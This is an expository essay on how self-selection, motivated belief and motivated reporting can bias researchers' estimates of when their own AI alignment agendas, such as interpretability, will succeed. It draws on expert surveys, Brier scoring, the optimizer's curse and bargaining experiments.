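# Selection effects and motivated reporting in researchers' estimates of their own agendas

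## What is being estimated, and where bias can enter

Selection effects and motivated reporting can both bias researchers' estimates of their own work in a predictable direction. A selection effect arises when the people who give an estimate differ from those who don't, for instance because hopeful people chose the work. Motivated reporting means stating an estimate that differs from one's belief because doing so brings a benefit, such as a grant. Both matter in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Few people know any one line of alignment research well enough to estimate when it will succeed, and many of those few work on it.

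In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei estimated when interpretability, the attempt to understand the inner workings of AI models, would provide a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced systems. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, an AI developer with its own interpretability team, wrote that on the current trajectory he "would bet strongly" on getting there within five to ten years. He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. In the same essay he urged rival companies to spend more on interpretability and mentioned open jobs on Anthropic's team.

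Anyone deciding what to fund before advanced AI arrives has to compare when a research agenda will mature with when the systems that need it will arrive. If interpretability matures in 2032 and those systems arrive in 2027, the money might do more good on cruder safeguards that are ready sooner. An agenda that is sure to succeed next year without help doesn't need the grant. But if the two dates are close, extra money could change which comes first.

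Policy documents also repeat such estimates. The Federation of American Scientists' memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* contrasts an estimate of five to ten years for interpretability with a forecast that human-level AI could arrive as early as 2027, and treats the gap as a problem for policymakers. The memo attributes the five-to-ten-year estimate to "AI companies" but cites only Amodei for it, and omits his proviso about the current trajectory.

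### What counts as success

An agenda is a line of research with its own stated goal and method. Examples include interpretability and agent foundations, which looks for a basic theory of goal-directed systems. A time-to-success estimate is the date when a researcher says an agenda will reach its goal, or the probability they give that it will do so by a given date. Optimistic bias is error towards dates that are too early or probabilities that are too high, and pessimistic bias is the reverse.

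These estimates depend on what counts as reaching the goal, and goals in this field are loosely defined. Amodei gives two for the same agenda. One is the MRI in five to ten years, and the other is Anthropic's aim to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The second leaves open which problems count and how reliable detection must be. He describes an exercise in which a red team planted a flaw in a model and several blue teams worked out what was wrong, some of them with interpretability tools. By a lenient standard that is already a small success, though it provides little evidence about flaws that nobody planted. His two target dates are three to eight years apart, and much of that gap comes from their different standards for success.

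The spread is wider for alignment as a whole. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on what it would take to solve the problem, counts it as solved once people have built superintelligent agents, can safely draw on their main benefits, and have not lost control of them. He describes but does not require the stricter standards of "safety at all scales", which would extend to the most powerful systems anyone could ever build, and "permanent safety", which would rule out losing control at any later time. His own definition does not guarantee safety for even the first few decades after superintelligence. Two researchers who expect the same future could therefore give very different dates for solving alignment, and one might say it will never be solved.

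The word "predict" is also ambiguous. AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts of AI progress, points out that some people predict the year when an event becomes more likely than not, and others the year when it is almost certain. "Bet strongly" could mean a probability of 70% or 95%.

If the standard for success isn't fixed, estimates can be biased even if no one lies. A researcher can picture an easy version of the goal when estimating a completion date and a hard version when explaining why the work needs five more years of funding. When the deadline arrives, the researcher can count whatever exists as success.

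### Three points of entry

Suppose that everyone has agreed on the bar. Bias can still enter through who answers, what they believe, and what they say.

People join an agenda because they already rate its chances highly, so self-selection affects who answers. Differences in who speaks up have a similar effect. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten authors writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade. Those who expect it before 2050 mention it and the others leave it out, so anyone collecting predictions finds only the early ones.

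Motivated belief is a sincere belief shifted by what the believer would like to be true. Motivated reporting changes the estimate a researcher states, but not what they believe. The stated estimate can be more optimistic or more pessimistic than the belief, and the pessimistic case is called pessimism signalling.

Measured in years from now, a stated estimate $E$ is then

$$E = T + e + s + b + r$$

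where $T$ is the true time to success, $e$ is ordinary error, $s$ is self-selection, $b$ is motivated belief and $r$ is motivated reporting. A negative term makes the estimate too early, which is optimistic. (For probabilities the signs flip, and probabilities are the safer choice for an agenda that may never succeed and so has no $T$.) The $s$ term needs some care, because self-selection changes nobody's mind. It picks out people whose errors already ran in the hopeful direction. So $s$ is the average error that a group brought with it on joining, and $e$ is each member's scatter around that average.

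Suppose the true time is 15 years and the stated estimate is 7. The researcher may have always thought 7 and joined for that reason. They may have thought 15 on joining and talked themselves down to 7 over years of work. Or they may still think 15 and have written 7 in a grant proposal. The stated estimate is the same in all three cases. The terms can also cancel, so that someone who has come to believe 7 but says 15 to sound sober is right by accident. One stated estimate gives one equation with five unknowns, and four remain even after the agenda has succeeded and $T$ is known.

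Separating the terms requires a second answer under changed conditions. Asking the same person in private should shrink $r$ and leave $s$ and $b$ unchanged. Isolating $b$ is harder, because people who work on something also learn about it. Little and Nunnari point out in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* that rational and motivated learning often look alike. To distinguish them, they vary the order in which people receive information. Order should not affect the final belief of someone who simply weighs the evidence, so a difference suggests that an early item changed how much the person wanted to believe a later one. Their subject is party politics, and the method would need adapting before anyone could try it on scientists.

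In one survey for funders, selection effects and motivated reporting are hard to separate. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers, starting with those who wrote key papers in the survey's 105 areas of AI reliability and security. The 53 who took part rated areas that matched their expertise and judged whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. All but one found at least one area both important and tractable, and O'Brien and colleagues call this optimism a strong signal for funders. It may be, but a respondent who rated several areas needed only one to qualify. People would also answer this way if they had chosen an area because it looked tractable, or if they had grown attached to it. Anonymity protects respondents' reputations but doesn't remove their wish to see their area funded. The survey team acknowledge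 that anonymity also prevented them from checking whether experts favoured their own fields.

Comparing different kinds of people is another way to get a second answer. An insider now works on the agenda, and an outsider has never worked on it, whatever they think of it. A sceptic has looked at the agenda and publicly doubts it. A former member worked on it and stopped, possibly out of optimism rather than disappointment. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. When optimists like him leave, the people who remain are more pessimistic on average, at least about the field as a whole.

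### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

A researcher who sounds hopeful or gloomy may be talking about any of these:

1. when their own agenda succeeds;
2. when the whole field succeeds, so that people can safely build and use advanced AI;
3. when human-level AI arrives;
4. how likely a catastrophe is.

A researcher can be optimistic about one agenda and pessimistic about the field, because a research direction can be promising without being enough to solve alignment. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports a survey of about 125 alignment researchers, who were most excited about interpretability and about evaluations, meaning tests of what models can and will do. The same researchers generally did not believe that alignment research was on track to solve the problem. The survey asked about research directions in general, so the answers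 don't show how respondents rated their own. For the field as a whole, the forecasting site Metaculus has tried to set a criterion by asking what share of alignment experts surveyed in 2029 will consider the techniques of the day sufficient. The forecast stood at 40.6%. The criterion is clear, but it is itself a poll of experts, so any bias in their judgement will also bias the result.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median arrival year for human-level AI of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters, people with a strong forecasting record. To count as human-level, a commercial system had to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. Both years are conditional on most of the panel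 agreeing before 2100 that such a system exists, which the median expert considered 80% likely.

The probability of catastrophe is a separate question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance if AI progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid, that AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. Such estimates can change even when an agenda makes no progress. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment.

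Some statements mix two of the quantities. In *The Plan*, John Wentworth, an agent foundations researcher, gives his programme a better than even chance of "working in time". That chance would fall if AI progress sped up, even if the research stayed the same. The "10-15 years" a few lines later is his median for human-level AI, but readers could mistake it for his estimate of when the programme will succeed.

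Incentives can push estimates of the four quantities in different directions. Someone raising money for an agenda gains if it looks achievable, if the rest of the field looks inadequate, and if AI looks close and dangerous, so the same motive produces optimism about the first quantity and pessimism about the others. Amodei partly fits this pattern. He feels "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way" and worries that there may not be time. An honest person would write the same about work that is promising but late, so the pattern alone does not establish bias.

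### Scoring an estimate

Once enough forecasts have come due, there are standard ways to mark them. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: of all the projects to which someone gives 80%, about 80% should succeed. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose that five of ten projects meet their deadlines:

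- saying 80% for each scores (5 × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.34;
- saying 50% for each scores (10 × 0.5²) / 10 = 0.25.

The hopeful forecaster has done worse than someone who always says 50%. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) describes how to split the score into three parts. The first is the uncertainty in the events themselves, here 0.25, which no forecaster can change. The second, confusingly called reliability, is the penalty for poor calibration, which for the hopeful forecaster is (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09. These two add up to 0.34. The third, resolution, lowers the score of a forecaster who can tell likely successes from likely failures. It is zero for both forecasters in the example, since each gives every project the same number.

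Good calibration is a modest achievement. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that someone who always states the correct base rate $b$ is well calibrated and has an expected Brier score of $b(1-b)$. If one agenda in ten succeeds, saying 10% every time scores 0.09, which looks very good but doesn't help a funder choose among the ten. Because the score depends on the base rate, scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. A single forecast is also weak evidence of calibration, since an event with a 90% chance still fails to happen one time in ten. Medicine and machine learning have enough resolved forecasts to be scored this way, but alignment agendas have very few.

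### Disagreement without bias

Without scores, disagreement between groups is not enough to establish bias, and groups disagree widely about AI. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposed views. The concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found a similar divide on a five-point scale of agreement. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, while academics and engineers both averaged above 3.

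Gaps like these show that somebody is far from the truth or that the groups know different things, but they don't show who is wrong or why. Two groups can disagree about every case while both are perfectly calibrated. Suppose that four of ten agendas will succeed. Outsiders who can't tell them apart give each a 40% chance. Better-informed people give five of them an 80% chance, and four of those succeed. They give the other five a 0% chance, and all of those fail. The groups differ by 40 points on every agenda and neither is biased, though the informed group is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.08 compared with the outsiders' 0.24.

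AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* reports that researchers working directly on human-level AI expected it about two decades sooner than other AI researchers did. Self-selection would predict this gap, but AI Impacts concedes that expertise could also explain it, since people closer to the work may know more. Agreement within a group is no better as evidence of sound judgement, because people who joined for the same reason tend to share the same error.

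## How self-selection into an agenda biases estimates

Researchers can be honest, read the evidence sensibly and still, as a group, give dates that are too early, simply because they chose what to work on. The argument has three premises:

1. Every estimate of an agenda contains some personal error, so people with the same evidence give different dates.
2. People join agendas that they rate highly.
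3. When they join, they don't adjust their estimates to allow for how they came to be there.

People who overrate an agenda are more likely to join it than people who underrate it, so insiders are too optimistic on average. Any one insider may still be right, or too pessimistic.

Self-selection biases estimates only through errors that differ from person to person. If everyone in a field makes the same mistake, perhaps because they have all read the same influential essay, it shifts insiders' and outsiders' estimates alike. A shared mistake could easily be the bigger problem, but comparing insiders with outsiders won't reveal it.

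### Why people overrate what they choose

The economist Eric Van den Steen (2004) formalized this idea in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*. His model has rational agents with differing priors, or different initial beliefs about what will work. Each agent picks the action they think is most likely to succeed. They are more likely to have overestimated that action's chances than underestimated them, so they tend to be overoptimistic about their own success.

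Suppose that five agendas each have a 50% chance of success, and that researchers' guesses about each one range evenly from 0 to 100%. Everyone joins the agenda they rate highest. The highest of five such guesses averages 83%, so insiders give their own agenda that chance on average, while people who joined one of the other four give it 42%. Each group sincerely believes that its agenda is well ahead of the rest. With twenty agendas to choose from, the insiders' average rises to 95%, although the true chance is still 50%.

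Van den Steen derives other biases from the same mechanism. Agents overestimate the precision of their estimates and their control over the outcome. They also credit success to their own choice and blame failure on outside factors, which can be correct reasoning from a biased starting point. Suppose a sound method fails 30% of the time through bad luck, and an unsound one always fails. After a failure, an insider who began 80% confident that the method was sound should still be 55% confident, and so should think bad luck the more likely cause. An outsider who began at 40% should drop to 17%. Both would be applying Bayes' rule correctly to the same event. In an earlier working paper, *Skill or Luck?*, Van den Steen (2002) points out that such biases hinder learning. An insider's optimism can therefore outlast several failed projects without any wishful thinking.

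The model takes differences in belief as given. But researchers often disagree because some have read more than others, and that possibility is the main difficulty for the argument.

### A worked example

The same mechanism works on dates. Suppose that an agenda truly needs 20 years and that everyone who considers it makes an independent error. Errors about dates are easier to handle as multiples than as years, because someone who is off by a factor of two might say 10 or 40. So let the errors be normal with a standard deviation of one doubling:

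$$E = 20 \times 2^{z}$$

where $E$ is the estimate in years and $z$ is a standard normal error. About two thirds of people will say something between 10 and 40 years, and the middle estimate is 20, which is correct.

Now let everyone whose estimate is under 10 years join. They are the people with $z$ below −1, or 16% of the total. Their average error is

$$-\frac{\varphi(1)}{\Phi(-1)} = -\frac{0.242}{0.159} \approx -1.53 \text{ doublings}$$

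where $\varphi$ is the height of the normal curve and $\Phi$ the area under it to the left of a point. Their geometric mean estimate, which is the average on the doubling scale, is therefore $20 \times 2^{-1.53}$, or about 7 years. Everyone else averages 0.29 doublings too late, or about 24 years.

So the insiders are wrong by a factor of nearly three and the others by only about a fifth. The two errors cancel when each group is weighted by its size, because 16% of 1.53 equals 84% of 0.29. A survey of everyone who had ever considered the agenda would therefore centre on 20 years. Nobody can run that survey, because a person who looked at the agenda for a week, thought "30 years" and moved on leaves no record. Whether pooling the insiders and outsiders who can be found comes close enough is a separate question.

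The size of the bias depends on how noisy the estimates are. Keeping the truth at 20 years and the threshold for joining at 10:

| Standard deviation of personal errors | Share who join | Insiders' mean estimate | Everyone else's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a doubling | 2% | 9 years | 20 years |
| One doubling | 16% | 7 years | 24 years |
| Two doublings | 31% | 4 years | 41 years |

Hardly any researchers join an agenda by mistake when they have better evidence about it, but when the evidence is poor, the estimates of those who join and those who don't end up a factor of ten apart, even though both groups are assessing the same agenda. Alignment agendas have loosely defined goals and almost no completed predecessors, so estimates of them are probably noisy.

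The example overstates the bias by assuming that people join an agenda only because they expect an early date. Many researchers join because of a supervisor, a salary or a city. If half the members joined for reasons like these and their errors average zero, the insiders' mean estimate rises from 7 years to about 12. Others may choose an agenda they expect to be slow because they think it matters most, and a field that attracted people who like hard problems could even be biased toward later dates.

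Which estimates are biased also depends on the beliefs that led people to join. People who think AI is dangerous have more reason to enter alignment research than those who don't, so selection into the field should produce pessimistic bias about catastrophe. Selection into an agenda within the field should produce optimistic bias about that agenda. An interpretability researcher may have been selected in both ways, and could be too pessimistic about AI and too optimistic about interpretability without having changed their mind about either.

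### The optimizer's curse

A funder who never joins an agenda can make the same mistake by choosing among several. Suppose five agendas each need 20 years, and the funder has one unbiased estimate for each, again with a standard deviation of one doubling. The funder backs the one with the shortest estimate. The lowest of five normal errors averages 1.16 standard deviations below zero, so selection alone makes the chosen estimate average about 9 years.

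The general result is called the optimizer's curse, after Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). If three options are equally good and the estimates of their value are unbiased, the highest estimate will exceed the true value by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The average excess grows with the number of options. Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, quotes a textbook calculation that puts it at about two standard deviations for 30 options. For the funder, the best-looking of 30 identical 20-year agendas would then appear to be about 5 years away.

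Real agendas differ, and the curse weakens as the true differences grow, though more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after finding a fault in their simulation. When the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, the corrected average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, up from 0.22. If the agendas truly need 10, 20 and 40 years and the estimates have errors of one doubling, the corrected figures imply that the funder picks the 10-year agenda 73% of the time, but that the chosen agenda still takes about 45% longer than its estimate on average.

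Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. Before comparing options, shrink each estimate towards the average for options of its kind, and shrink noisy estimates more. When both the errors and the true values are normal, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat{x} = m + \alpha\,(x - m), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

where $x$ is the original estimate, $m$ is the average true value for options of this kind, $\tau$ is the spread of true values around it, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors. For dates, everything goes on the doubling scale.

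Suppose a researcher estimates that an agenda will take 7 years, when agendas of that kind average 20 years with a true spread of one doubling. If the researcher's errors are also one doubling, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the corrected estimate is about 12 years. With errors of half a doubling it is about 9 years, and with errors of two doublings about 16. In the original worked example, every agenda needs 20 years, so the true spread and $\alpha$ are both zero, everyone who applied the correction would estimate 20 years, and nobody would join.

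The correction works because the funder knows the estimate and wants the true date. The errors of an unbiased estimate average out for a given true date, but they do not average out among agendas with very early estimates.

It is hard to find $m$, $\tau$ and $\sigma$. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post objected that it isn't obvious which prior to use. The statistician Andrew Gelman notes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that Smith and Winkler use a hierarchical Bayesian analysis. Methods of that kind can estimate the average and the spread from the whole batch of estimates. But if the estimate for each research agenda comes from its own insiders, the whole batch is too early. Its average will be something like 7 years, and shrinking the estimates towards 7 won't correct this. The average has to come from finished projects, or from people who didn't choose the agenda they are judging, and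 alignment has few finished projects.

### Do people make the correction?

The third premise is that people don't adjust for their own selection. Jordan Tong, Daniel Feiler and Anastasia Ivantsova tested this in four studies with students and managers for *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*. Participants estimated the sale prices of houses, the scores of job candidates or the money in jars, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science*. Their estimates were generally unbiased when they judged options independently, but when an option was part of a set, they significantly overestimated the best one.

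One of the experiments resembles a researcher's choice of agenda. According to *Curb Your Enthusiasm*, published by Feiler's employer, the Tuck School of Business, participants looked at listing sheets for six recently sold houses, chose the one they thought had sold for the most, and then estimated its price. They overestimated significantly compared with people who estimated the price of a single house assigned at random.

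Motivated belief could also explain that result, since people like to think well of what they have picked. A later experiment therefore collected the estimates before the choice, and participants already overestimated the houses they later chose. A wish to justify a choice can't affect estimates made before it, so this part of the bias comes from selection. Feiler's advice is to "pick the one that looks best, then curb your expectations for it". Belief change after joining is a further effect, and these experiments provide little evidence about it.

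The overestimation grew when the true values were close together, when people were more uncertain about them, and when there were more options. A new alignment researcher faces high uncertainty and dozens of possible agendas, so in those respects the laboratory results may understate the problem. But the participants spent minutes on houses they had no stake in, while a researcher may spend months deciding and will hear objections from colleagues along the way. The studies show that people don't naturally correct for selection, but they don't show that experts never do.

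Feiler and Tong followed this up with five experiments on new products in *From Noise to Bias*. They argue that people use their own noisy reading of the evidence directly as their forecast, without allowing enough for its uncertainty. This causes no bias on average for a product considered in isolation, but it leads to overconfidence when people also select which product to launch. In terms of the correction above, people behave as if $\alpha$ were close to 1.

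People may also learn from a filtered sample as if it were complete, which economists call selection neglect. Somebody judging a new agenda will look at how earlier ones turned out, but the record contains only agendas that someone thought worth pursuing.

In *Investment Strategy and Selection Bias*, Jehiel (2018) gives an example in which half of all possible businesses are lucrative and half are poor. Investors form their impressions independently. A lucrative business is equally likely to seem good or medium to an investor, and a poor one is equally likely to seem bad or medium. A business that seems medium therefore has a 50% chance of being lucrative, and Jehiel sets the cost of investing high enough that investing on a medium impression is a mistake.

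A newcomer who doesn't know these odds checks how existing businesses that also give a medium impression have done. If the established investors are rational, they opened only businesses that struck them as good, all of which are lucrative, so the newcomer finds a 100% success rate and invests. If they are as naive as the newcomer and opened medium-looking businesses too, the newcomer finds a success rate of two thirds, which is still too high but less misleading. A naive newcomer therefore overestimates the chance of success more when the established investors are more careful.

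This result also depends on errors being personal, meaning that people form separate impressions of each business. If everyone saw each business the same way, the medium-looking businesses in the record would also have looked medium to their owners, and the success rate would be accurate.

The experiments Jehiel cites are evidence that people neglect selection when the filter is not salient or is hard to adjust for. He also mentions an experiment by Camerer and Lovallo in which people decided whether to enter contests of skill and failed to allow for their competitors having chosen to enter too. Most alignment researchers could probably explain self-selection if asked, but it is much less salient inside a research group, where everyone they talk to has also joined.

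*Rational learning and information sampling* proves that people's judgements can be systematically biased even when they process their information without error and know how the sample came about. This happens when their search is "interested", meaning that they care about what they get from the options they sample. Something similar could happen with agendas. Someone whose first impression is poor stops reading, so an impression that was poor only by bad luck is never corrected, while someone whose first impression is good starts work and finds out about the problems. If so, much of the gap between insiders and outsiders would come from outsiders who are too pessimistic.

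### An attempt to measure the effect

AI Impacts tried to measure this bias in predictions of when human-level AI will arrive, rather than in estimates of an agenda's success. It used a collection of public predictions known as the MIRI dataset. The predictions made since 2000 include 13 from researchers working directly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), 16 from other AI researchers, 6 from futurists and 6 from other people. AI Impacts found that AGI researchers expected human-level AI two decades earlier than other AI researchers did. It also found that AI researchers expected it several decades earlier than the people in the last group, and that futurists expected it slightly earlier than AGI researchers, but both of these comparisons rest on very small samples.

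AI Impacts treats the gaps as a probable upper limit on the selection bias, because wishful thinking and other biases could account for part of them and it sees few reasons to expect an effect in the opposite direction. It also notes that pessimism in the group that stayed out should account for only a small part of each gap, because that group is much larger. In the worked example, likewise, insiders' estimates are 1.53 doublings too early and everyone else's are 0.29 doublings too late.

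Selection matters more when the selected people also supply most of the predictions. Of the surveys that AI Impacts had recorded, 80% targeted AI or AGI researchers, and about half of those targeted AGI researchers specifically. AI Impacts concluded that published predictions were probably too early by something on the order of decades.

Later evidence counts against that conclusion. AI progress up to late 2026 has been much faster than most researchers outside AGI expected, which favours the people who gave early dates. No system yet meets the strict definition of human-level AI that the Forecasting Research Institute put to its panel, so the predictions can't all be scored. But adding two decades to the AGI researchers' dates to correct for selection would probably have made them less accurate. The researchers outside AGI seem to have made the larger error, if either group did.

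Some of the AGI researchers surely did know more, but selection can also make a group more accurate by luck. In the worked example, the truth could be 10 years while the whole field shares an error that centres its estimates on 20. The people who say under 10 would still join and still average about 7, while everyone else would still average 24. The insiders would then be much closer to the truth, only because they leaned in the direction that happened to be right. All the predictions in the dataset concern a single event, so they provide only one test of which group had the better judgement.

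Researchers can also predict their field's progress accurately while overestimating their own agenda. Many AGI researchers in the 2000s were building hand-designed cognitive architectures, but most of the later progress came from large neural networks trained on huge amounts of data. One of these researchers could have been roughly right about when human-level AI would arrive and still far too optimistic that their own agenda would produce it.

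### Do insiders simply know more?

Judging an agenda properly takes months. The people who have spent those months are mostly those who joined, and they joined because of what they found. They have seen unpublished results and know which obstacles turned out to be minor, while many outsiders have read an abstract and a critical blog post. On most subjects, it is sensible to defer to specialists without asking whether they selected themselves. But suppose insiders estimate that an agenda needs 7 years and outsiders estimate 24. The agenda may need 7 years, with outsiders wrong because they know too little, but selection would produce the same estimates if it needed 20.

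A stronger form of the objection is that able people look for agendas that will work, so the fact that many of them have joined one is itself evidence in its favour. Subtracting a standard amount from all insiders' optimism ignores that evidence.

I think this has to be partly right, and the arithmetic allows for it.

Suppose that the true time an agenda needs varies by one doubling around 20 years, that personal errors are also one doubling, and that people join any agenda they estimate at under 10 years. The agendas they join really are better, needing about 11 years on average, against 24 for those they turn down. Yet the joiners' average estimate is about 6 years, which is too early by a factor of nearly two. Knowledge and selection bias both lower the joiners' estimates in this case, and what matters is how much each contributes.

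Philosophy of religion shows how hard it is to tell whether specialists favor a view because of selection or because they know the subject better. Philosophers of religion are far more often theists than other philosophers are, and no future outcome will show which group is right. The obvious explanation for the difference is that believers find the subject more worthwhile and go into it. But specialists also know the arguments about God's existence best, and would be the first to notice if the arguments for theism were good. An atheist philosopher who attributes the whole difference to selection must also account for selection among non-specialists, since someone who finds theism absurd has little reason to spend a career on it.

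Many people are confident that selection explains the theists but would not say the same about interpretability researchers, or would say it only about agendas they already doubt. To be consistent, they need to name a difference between the cases that doesn't depend on their own views about theism or the agenda.

The most useful data would be estimates from everyone who seriously considered the field, collected before any of them entered it, with follow-up over several years. If selection explains the gap, future insiders were already more hopeful before they had studied the subject. If knowledge explains it, people should become more hopeful as they study, and the change should be just as large in those who then go elsewhere. For philosophers of religion, this would mean asking students what they believe before and after their first course.

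People who enter a field by accident can also help show the effect of self-selection. A philosopher might have to teach the philosophy of religion because a colleague fell ill, and a doctoral student might get an interpretability project because the supervisor had funding for one. If the evidence is what persuades people, those who entered by accident should end up about as convinced as those who chose the field. A training programme with more qualified applicants than places could run a stronger test by assigning agendas by lottery. It would have to collect estimates early, before years of commitment could change them.

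A funder could also pay outsiders to spend a month studying an agenda's papers, code and unpublished results. If their estimates moved towards the insiders' estimate, that would suggest the outsiders had lacked information. If their estimates didn't change, selection would look more likely, although a month may be too short to learn what insiders know.

Research agendas produce results along the way, so insiders and outsiders can both forecast which of twenty milestones an agenda will reach within a year, and their forecasts can be scored. Selection for optimism raises insiders' probabilities across the board, but it doesn't help them tell which milestones will succeed. Knowledge does help, and would show up as better resolution in their Brier scores. Insiders could well have both optimism and knowledge, in which case their probabilities would be too high overall but they would rank the milestones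 better than any outsider. A funder could then use the insiders' ranking but adjust their probabilities downward.

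## How commitment changes what researchers believe about their work

Self-selection can explain why researchers are hopeful when they join an agenda, but not why they would grow more hopeful afterwards. Suppose a researcher gives an agenda a 40% chance of success when joining and 70% three years later. The work may have gone well enough to justify 70%. But the researcher has also published on the agenda, recruited students to it and turned down other jobs, and would now find it painful to conclude that it won't work. Some of the 30-point increase may therefore be motivated belief.

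Committed researchers probably come to believe what they want to be true through hundreds of small choices about what to read, how hard to check a result and which objections to keep in mind, rather than through a deliberate decision, which is rare. Each choice can be slightly biased and still look reasonable.

### How small biases might add up

Commitment can affect which evidence people look for. In the meta-analysis *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, Hart and colleagues (2009) found that people's odds of choosing material that supported their view were about 1.9 times their odds of choosing material that opposed it. People also look harder for counterexamples to claims they don't want to be true. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002) gave people a rule and asked which of four cards they would turn over to test it. When the rule implied that they might die early, about half picked the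 cards that could disprove it, compared with about 15% when the rule was less threatening.

Commitment can also affect how researchers judge evidence. An interpretability researcher whose method fails on a new model will probably look for a bug, and sometimes there is one. If the method works, the researcher is more likely to write up the result. Over a few years this habit corrects many false failures and few false successes, even if every check is competent. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) reports a similar pattern in politics. People with strong views and good knowledge of the subject spent 25–50% longer on arguments against their side, mostly finding fault with them, although they were told to be objective. In similar experiments, people typically rate evidence that supports their views about 10% higher than evidence that contradicts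 them.

Memory seems to matter less. Some studies find that people recall arguments they agree with about 10% better than arguments they disagree with, while others find no difference or the reverse, perhaps because irritating objections are hard to forget.

Each of these biases looks modest, but their effects on a belief multiply. Suppose an insider reads 1.9 times as much favourable evidence as unfavourable, rates it 10% higher and remembers 10% more of it. The favourable side then gets about 2.3 times the weight (1.9 × 1.1 × 1.1). The insider's estimated odds of success need not rise by the same factor, which would turn an even chance into 70%.

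That last step doesn't follow, because the shift also depends on how much evidence there is. Suppose that all the evidence for an agenda would multiply the odds of success by $k$, and all the evidence against it would divide them by $k$. A fair reader who starts at even odds stays there. An insider who gives the favourable side $w$ times the weight ends up with odds of

$$\frac{k^{w}}{k} = k^{\,w-1}$$

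With $w$ at 2.3, the insider's probability is 56% if $k$ is 1.2, 71% if $k$ is 2, and 95% if $k$ is 10. So the three biases compound, but the resulting error can be small or huge. They distort the estimate most when there is a lot of evidence on both sides, because there is more to be selective about.

The factor of 2.3 is doubtful. People may forget an argument because they judged it weak, so the memory bias may partly count the judging bias twice. Selective reading has less effect on an expert who already knows the main arguments on both sides. Referees and rivals also bring up evidence that an insider would have skipped. But most of what researchers know about their agenda comes from colleagues, whose summaries already reflect the same biases. If colleagues doubled the effect on everyone's reading, $w$ would be far above 2.3, but nobody has measured this in a research group.

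Extra scrutiny of unwelcome results can be rational. A physicist who reads about a perpetual motion machine should look for the mistake, and would do so even with no stake in the outcome. Similarly, an insider who joined a research agenda on strong evidence has reason to look for mistakes in results that contradict it. To separate the effect of commitment from the effect of that evidence, researchers need to assign commitment to people who didn't choose it.

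### Assigning people to a side

Practising lawyers tend to be too hopeful about their own cases. But lawyers have some choice over which side they work for, so self-selection could explain this. Assigning people to sides at random rules out that explanation, because the two groups then start with the same beliefs on average, and any later difference in their predictions must come from the role.

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues ran experiments based on a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, in which the plaintiff claimed $100,000. They assigned one person in each pair to be the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and gave both the same 27 pages of testimony. Before negotiating, each predicted what a real judge had awarded after reading the same material, and earned a reward for coming close. The judge had awarded $30,560. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and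 Issacharoff, 1997) reports a version with MBA students, in which plaintiffs predicted $21,783 more than defendants on average. In another condition, participants first had to list the weaknesses in their own case, and the gap fell to $4,676. This suggests that people had been neglecting weaknesses they could list when asked.

*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes an earlier experiment by the same group, from 1995, that tested when the bias arises. Some participants learned their role before reading the testimony, and others only after they had read it and made their predictions. The hypothesis was that it is easier to read in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate already made. Knowing the role first widened the gap between plaintiffs and defendants by about $25,500. By the same logic, researchers who study an agenda before they have any stake in it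 should form better estimates than those who do most of their reading after joining.

The size of this effect is uncertain. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their roles first again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still count the replication as successful, which seems generous. The effect on predictions of the judge's award fell from 0.93 standard deviations to 0.39.

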